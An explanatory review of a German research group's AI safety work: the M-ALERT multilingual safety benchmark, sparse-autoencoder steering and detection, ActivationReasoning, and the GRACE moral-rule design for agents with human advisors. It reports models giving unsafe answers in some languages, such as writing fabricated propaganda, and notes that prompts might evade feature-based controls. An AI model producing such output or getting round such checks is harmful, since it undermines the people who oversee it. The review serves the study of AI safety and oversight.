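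Llama Guard, Meta's safeguard for text, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. A model's score in a category is the share of its answers marked safe, and its overall score is the average across categories, weighted by the number of prompts in each. Tedeschi and colleagues tested ten models. On prompts inviting insults about people's bodies, Llama 2 gave safe answers every time and Alpaca, an early open chatbot, 72 percent of the time. Even GPT-4 was weak in some areas, such as questions about cannabis.

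### The same prompt in five languages

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) translated the 15,000 ordinary prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish for *LLMs Lost in Translation*. The translations and the English originals make up the 75,000 prompts of M-ALERT. The latest version of the paper, from June 2025, covers about 40 models, ten of them in depth. In it, a model counts as safe in a language if at least 99 percent of its answers pass, and as highly unsafe if fewer than 90 percent do. None of the ten reached 99 percent in all five languages, although Google's Gemma 2 came very close.

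The overall scores hide much larger differences within categories. The table shows some of the widest gaps for a single model.

| Model | Subject of the prompts | Most safe answers | Fewest safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | Extreme thinness | English, 88.5% | French, 42.6% |
| Mistral Small | Propaganda | Spanish, 90.7% | English, 46.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Propaganda | Spanish, 97.8% | English, 55.1% |
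| Llama 3 | Tax evasion | English, 100% | Italian, 67.7% |
| Command R | Kidnapping | English, 90.5% | Spanish, 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | Propaganda | Spanish, 85.4% | German, 62.3% |

In M-ALERT, English was often the least safe language on propaganda, even though developers have the most safety data for it. Llama 3.1 would write a fabricated news story when asked in English but refuse the same request in German. Its overall score in English was still 97.2 percent, partly because M-ALERT's overall scores seem to be plain averages over the 32 categories. One very weak category therefore lowers the overall score only slightly, even if it contains many prompts.

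Friedrich and colleagues also counted how often a model's answers to one prompt got the same verdict in all five languages. For QwQ, a Chinese reasoning model, the figure was 89.4 percent, although it scored between 97.1 and 98.3 percent in each language. They take this as a sign that the inconsistency is worse than it appears from the separate scores. But multiplying QwQ's five scores also gives 89.4 percent, the expected result if failures in different languages were unrelated. This could mean that its safety training works separately in each language. It could also be chance, because the researchers let the models pick words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Running the English prompts twice would have helped distinguish these explanations. Chance can't explain the gaps in the table, though, since every category has at least 100 prompts.

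Size mattered less than safety training. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters did better than some models with 22 to 32 billion. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 69 percent before it was trained to follow instructions and 99 percent afterwards.

### Can the translations and the judge be trusted?

A bad translation could turn a risky prompt into a harmless one, or into nonsense. The researchers therefore translated each prompt with three systems and kept the version that scored highest on COMET, an automatic quality measure. They dropped the 0.2 percent of prompts for which no translation was good enough. The translations also scored highly on a second measure not used in the selection, and human reviewers gave a sample of 100 prompts an average of 0.95 out of 1. The reviewers were co-authors or close colleagues.

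Errors at this rate could obscure a difference of a point or two, but not one of 32 points. The translations also can't have caused Llama 3's failures, because Llama 3.1 received the same Italian prompts about tax and answered 99.7 percent of them safely.

The bigger worry is that M-ALERT's judge, Llama Guard 3, may be stricter in one language than in another. On a sample, its verdicts scored 84 percent against those of human reviewers on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. When GPT-4o checked the verdicts, it agreed with 90 percent. Both figures are averages over the languages, so they can't rule out a judge that is too strict in Italian and too lenient in English. For the gaps in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the researchers also read answers themselves and found the verdicts correct. Those two findings therefore look solid, but small differences between languages, or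 between models that score near 99 percent, mean little.

The scores are probably somewhat too high overall. Llama Guard 3 sometimes passed unsafe answers, and the researchers cut every answer off after 200 tokens (fragments of words), so they would have missed any harmful text after that point. Some developers may also have trained on the ALERT prompts, which had been public for months. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, because M-ALERT has no harmless prompts for checking whether a model is still useful.

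The newest of the ten systems are Gemini 2.0 and QwQ, which both date from early 2025 and scored about 98 percent. Safety scores tended to rise with release date, but today's leading models are several generations newer, so these results are weak evidence of how they would score. The problem persisted, at least in small open models. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao compared safety training in English alone with training in English and Italian on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and found a significant safety gap between the languages.

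### Related work on stereotypes and shared benchmarks

Friedrich and colleagues cite a study by several of the same researchers, which found that prompting image generators in multiple languages magnifies gender stereotypes and that rewording the prompt may not help. Grammar is probably part of the reason. The ordinary German word for a doctor, "Arzt", is masculine, so a prompt that is neutral in English suggests a man in German. The group's prompt set for such audits, MAGBIG, complements its earlier work on balancing pictures of occupations.

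Schramowski and Friedrich also took part in AILuminate, an effort to agree on one AI safety benchmark across companies and universities. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops common tests for AI. Both are among about a hundred authors credited on the first full version, published in 2025, and Schramowski also worked on the 2024 draft. With so many authors, it is hard to tell what each contributed.

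DFKI has promoted the multilingual work as its own, citing M-ALERT and Safe Latent Diffusion in a release on idw before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In 2026, researchers from DFKI and its centre CERTAIN presented work on safe AI and organised a workshop at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*.

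## Steering models from the inside and giving agents moral rules, 2024 to 2026

LlavaGuard and M-ALERT evaluate pictures and answers after a model has produced them. From 2024 the Darmstadt group also worked on intervening earlier, while a language model is still computing, as Safe Latent Diffusion does for image generators. This is difficult because a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes, are hard to interpret. A model represents more concepts than there are numbers in each list, so it stores them as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition. The same number might rise for insults, legal terms and Portuguese, so lowering it to stop the insults would also affect how the model handles legal terms and Portuguese.

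### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that separates these patterns. In the group's main experiments, it takes the 4,096 numbers that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, computes at one layer for each token. An encoder converts them into a list of 24,576 numbers, keeps the 2,048 largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original 4,096 from those 2,048, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt list. Each entry in the longer list is a feature. The decoder stores a direction in the language model's space for each feature and adds it to the rebuilt list when the feature is active.

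Ideally each feature would be monosemantic, meaning it stands for exactly one concept. But training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't require features to match concepts that people have words for. If insults and swearing usually occur together, using one feature for both reduces accuracy very little. A broad concept can also be spread over dozens of features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found some features whose activations for different concepts overlapped completely, as in the original model, while others separated the concepts clearly.

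The group's answer was to choose in advance which feature would represent a concept. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tied one feature to a label such as "toxic" during training. Users can then read that feature to detect toxicity before the model generates text, or add or subtract its direction to turn toxicity up or down. The language model itself stays unchanged. For the moral direction of 2021, by contrast, the researchers had to search a finished model. Härle and colleagues presented SCAR at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* extended it to several concepts at once.

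### A score for how cleanly a feature fits a concept

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, then asked how well ordinary features match concepts at all. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) starts from texts with and without a concept. A decision tree, a simple classifier that asks one yes-or-no question after another, finds the single feature that best tells the two groups apart. Call its accuracy $a_0$. The researchers then remove that feature and find the best remaining one, with accuracy $a_1$. They also let the tree use more and more features and record the accuracy $A_i$ at each step $i$, up to $n$ steps. The score for one concept is

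$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{L + G}{2}, \qquad L = 2\,(a_0 - a_1), \qquad G = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - a_0)$$

$L$ is high if accuracy falls sharply without the best feature, and $G$ is high if adding further features brings no improvement. If one feature identifies the concept every time and the others are only 50 percent accurate, the level of chance, then $L$, $G$ and the score are all 1. One publicly available autoencoder for Llama 3 had a best feature with 75 percent accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by only five points, so $L$ was 0.10, and $G$ was 0.79. The score is 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or about a third.

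Low scores are misleading because an autoencoder with no information about a concept still scores 0.25. Its best feature is right half the time, removing that feature changes nothing and adding other features doesn't help, so $L$ is 0 and $G$ is 1. Ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.27 in the experiments, although their best features were right 70 percent of the time. The score is therefore a poor basis for saying that one autoencoder is twice as monosemantic as another, and the accuracies are worth reading alongside it.

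The accompanying training method, the guided sparse autoencoder, applies the idea behind SCAR to many concepts. It reserves one feature for each concept. In addition to the rebuilding error, training uses a second penalty that grows as a feature's value moves away from its label. The researchers trained it on toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and telephone numbers.

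| Concept | Best feature's accuracy, ordinary | Best feature's accuracy, guided | FMS, ordinary | FMS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69% | 78% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 69% | 89% | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information (average) | 71% | 91% | 0.28 | 0.62 |

For all 26 concepts, the most informative feature was the one the researchers had assigned. An ordinary autoencoder needed 41 features on average to reach the same accuracy, and more than 750 for some concepts, including usernames. This is a substantial improvement in detection, but other features still carry part of each concept. When the feature assigned to toxicity is removed, the next best one still detects it with 71 percent accuracy, down from 78 percent and slightly better than any single feature in the ordinary autoencoder. Toxicity, the concept that matters most for safety, was the hardest to isolate.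 Härle and colleagues suspect that it is really several concepts, such as hate speech and profanity, and suggest labelling these separately.

To steer the model, a program scales the feature's decoder direction to the length of the activations, multiplies it by a factor α and adds the result to the activations. At α = −0.5, for example, it adds a vector half as long as the activation, pointing away from the concept. The success score is the average of a rating for whether the text shows the desired property and a rating for grammar and coherence. On toxicity, the guided autoencoder scored 0.98, two older steering methods 0.97, the ordinary autoencoder 0.95 and the unsteered model 0.89. The guided autoencoder's advantage was larger for private information, where it scored 0.53, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary one and 0.42 for each of the two older methods.

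The method needs labelled examples for every concept, so the labelling work grows with the number of concepts. Härle and colleagues point out that the method can also increase toxicity as easily as reduce it.

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025. DFKI (2025) presented this research as the work of Kersting and Schramowski's team in its Darmstadt department. According to its acknowledgements, the paper was part of a collaboration between TU Darmstadt and the research arm of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and received support from DFKI.

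### Applying logic to what the features detect

In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) treat each detected concept as a proposition that is true or false, and apply rules written by a user to them. Of the Darmstadt work, this comes closest to what Kersting meant when he argued that people can combine rules with networks.

Their running example is a rule for a concept that the system has no feature for:

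$$\text{Bridge} \land \text{San Francisco} \land \text{USA} \rightarrow \text{Golden Gate Bridge}$$

For example, a text about a failed selfie might score 0.9 for "Bridge", 0.7 for "San Francisco" and 0.4 for "USA" (the numbers are invented). If each concept has a threshold of 0.3, all three propositions count as true, and the rule adds "Golden Gate Bridge" to the list. The program then applies any other rule whose conditions are now met, such as one from "Golden Gate Bridge" to "landmark", until nothing new follows. It can then steer the model towards or away from a conclusion by adding or subtracting the matching decoder directions. If the threshold for "USA" were 0.5, the rule would not apply, no matter how high the score for "Bridge" was. The logic is exact, but its inputs depend on these thresholds, which the method sets by finding the value that works best on labelled examples.

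A concept can correspond to one feature, a weighted group of features or a small decision tree over features. The tree is useful where context matters because it can, for example, treat a slur as hateful unless other features indicate educational text.

The researchers tested the method on puzzles that require deduction. In PrOntoQA, a model has to apply up to five rules in a row. In Rail2Country, it has to match the colours of a train's carriages to a country's flag. The harder version replaces "red" with phrases like "coloured like a tomato". ProverQA uses more natural language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

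| Task | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | The same with ActivationReasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, colours described | 29.7 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 46.4 |

With Google's Gemma 2 in place of Llama, the method also beat GPT-4o on both versions of Rail2Country, at 93.7 and 86.0 percent.

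These comparisons favour the method because Helff and colleagues converted each problem's rules into logic and gave them to the rule engine, whereas the other models had to find the rules in the text. A rule engine makes no more mistakes in five steps than in one, so the constant 95 percent is unsurprising. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a current model could probably do five-step deductions easily. The results do show that features can supply a rule engine with sufficiently accurate inputs, even when a text only hints at a colour.

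For safety, the group used BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts harmful text into 14 categories. The rules were as simple as possible, such as "terrorism implies unsafe". Balanced accuracy averaged 57.9 percent when the researchers picked the most active feature for each category. It rose to 73.4 percent with one feature per concept chosen by their own method, 79.2 percent with a group of features and 83.0 percent with decision trees. Accuracy for terrorism rose from 52.2 to 86.0 percent, but for misinformation about ethics, law and safety it rose only from 50.7 to 62.0 percent, apparently because the autoencoder had no suitable features for that category.

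That improvement comes almost entirely from choosing features and thresholds better, since the logical rules only relabel a category as unsafe. The test also measured only whether the system recognised unsafe text, not whether its conclusions could steer the model to a safer answer, and the comparison included no dedicated safeguard model. The experiment therefore supports ActivationReasoning more as a detector than as a means of control.

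### Is it better just to ask the model?

Prompting, a simpler method, is the main challenge to steering through features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering Gemma 2. They found that prompting, such as telling the model to write about baseball, worked better than every alternative, including using a sparse autoencoder to find the model's baseball feature and turn it up. Finetuning, which means training the model further on examples, came second. Härle and colleagues didn't include a plain instruction among the methods they compared, so their results don't show whether steering through features works better than prompting.

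*Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled datasets, rather than a language model's descriptions, to identify what each autoencoder feature represents. The features then steered models much better than AxBench had reported, though still slightly less well than prompting. This supports the Darmstadt approach, which has relied on labelled data since SCAR, but doesn't establish a practical advantage over prompting.

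Steering could still have an advantage over prompting when users are trying to get around the rules. A user can add text to argue against an instruction in a prompt, but no wording switches off a program that changes the activations. However, a clever prompt might produce harmful text without activating the targeted feature, and the toxicity results suggest that it could use other features. Comparing prompting and steering under deliberate attack would be more informative here than another benchmark of cooperative requests.

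Other researchers are also refining the measurements. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measure separately whether people can understand a feature and whether changing it has an effect, since control requires both. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists FMS, which can only assess labeled concepts, among the existing measures and proposes one that needs no concept labels.

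### GRACE: reasons instead of a list of rules

Steering changes what a model writes, but an AI agent also acts, for instance by sending messages or making calls. At the IASEAI conference in Paris in February 2026, researchers from DFKI's sites in Saarbrücken and Darmstadt presented GRACE, a design for keeping such agents within moral limits. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, including Schramowski but not Kersting. All five list DFKI as an affiliation, so GRACE is easier to attribute to DFKI than most of the earlier work.

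Jahn and colleagues object that current agents use one learned system to decide both what would achieve the goal and what is morally acceptable, so nobody can inspect, dispute or correct the moral part separately. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit logic to determine which types of action are permitted, and a decision module, which contains the original agent, chooses the most useful permitted action. A third module checks proposed actions and blocks those that are not permitted.

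The moral module works with types of action because moral judgements depend on how an act is described. Jahn and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. Nobody has a moral reason to avoid moving a finger as such. Similarly, an agent can have a reason to "protect this information" but not to generate or avoid a particular string of characters.

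The logic comes from another philosopher, John Horty. A reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something, and GRACE expresses it as a default rule, one that holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. A "reason theory" has three parts: the kinds of fact that matter, the default rules that connect them to types of action, and a ranking of the rules. In each situation, the module checks which facts hold, fills them into the rules and looks for conflicts. When two rules conflict, the lower-ranked one drops out. The ranking can be incomplete, and if it doesn't order the two rules, both types of action remain permitted.

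Unlike a fixed list of prohibitions, this approach does not require anyone to write every exception into the rule, because a defeated reason still exists and applies again in the next case. It also partly avoids the qualification problem that Kersting had raised, because people can add exceptions as they meet them.

### How the therapy assistant learns a rule

Jahn and colleagues demonstrate GRACE on an imaginary AI therapist. In this example, GRACE starts with the first two rules in the table and learns the third. They stress that they are not recommending the hasty use of AI in therapy.

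| Rule | If | Then | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information is private | Protect it | Below both others |
| 2 | The patient expresses a wish | Follow it | Above rule 1 |
| 3 (learned) | Harm is foreseeable | Report it | Above rule 1, not ranked against rule 2 |

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Rule 1 applies because the patient's location is private, but rule 2 doesn't because the patient has made no request. The only type of action permitted is protecting the location, so the assistant can't send help there and does nothing.

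A moral advisor, whom DFKI also calls a "moral instructor", then reviews the case. The advisor states what the agent did, what type of action it should have taken and why. Here the assistant did nothing but should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The module checks for an existing rule to this effect, finds none and adds rule 3. It ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case, which here means rule 1.

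Next, a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Rule 3 defeats rule 1, so privacy no longer prevents a report. But reporting conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked rules 2 and 3. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the wish. In the example, the decision module chooses to report because that best fits its goal of providing good therapy.

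Jahn and colleagues see this freedom as useful because the decision module can estimate how serious the risk is. But it also exposes the design's weakest point, since the hardest moral question in the example, whether to override a suicidal patient's wish, is left to the learned system that GRACE was supposed to relieve of moral judgement. The advisor gives feedback only when something has gone wrong, so if the assistant happens to report the danger, nobody adds the missing ranking, and the gap might go unnoticed until the assistant makes the opposite choice with another patient.

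The first message raises a different problem. The system learned rule 3 because it had already failed someone. In therapy, developers would have to think of such cases in advance and simulate them. The new rule's general wording could also cause trouble, since a patient who plans to go out drinking has announced a foreseeable harm too. In practice, another neural network would probably decide whether that counts, which would bring back the difficulty with LlavaGuard's written policies.

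For now, the case for GRACE rests mostly on argument. Two small implementations, one for agents that learn by reinforcement and one for language models, show that such a system is feasible. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full open-source version and plan to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance, how reliably agents keep to them in new situations and how well the system learns from real human overseers.

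### Who should be the instructor?

The advisor has the final say over the agent's moral rules, but Jahn and colleagues leave open who or what the advisor is. It could be a user, a human overseer, a committee of experts, a set of principles from a public process or some combination of these.

The choice of advisor would change what the therapy assistant does. Patients could rank their own wishes above everything else, even in a crisis. A clinic might prefer to report every possible risk to protect itself from liability. An expert committee would probably be more balanced, but it couldn't review thousands of conversations a day. If several advisors were combined and one put the patient's wish above reporting while another did the reverse, the ranking could not contain both. Somebody would have to decide whose view counts, because the logic doesn't determine that. GRACE does at least make the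 authority visible, since an affected patient could ask who added rule 3 and why, whereas the moral direction drew its norms from the unknown people who wrote BERT's training texts.

The advisor also has to know enough about the situation to judge, but Jahn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that advisors usually see only part of it, and not necessarily the same part as the agent. At the same conference, Schramowski and Baum organised a workshop on the wider subject of human oversight with Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg and Johann Laux of Oxford. According to DFKI, the participants discussed how oversight differs from other forms of human involvement and what makes it effective, with reference to the EU's AI regulation. DFKI's account doesn't include any conclusions.

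GRACE appears to be the main 2026 paper on agents or model internals by either Schramowski or Kersting. DFKI researchers also presented more than 20 papers at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, and several at CVPR 2026, but the department's news page doesn't show which of them came from the department.

The department's other project on agents is the crisis management pilot. According to DFKI, an agentic system predicts the parties' behaviour from a description of the crisis, so that decision-makers can take more factors into account. In its announcement, DFKI names no partner and gives no test results. Testing would be difficult because serious crises are rare and the parties' behaviour depends partly on decisions that the predictions are meant to influence. A fair first test would use crises that occurred after the underlying model's training data ends, since that data may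 include the outcomes of earlier ones.
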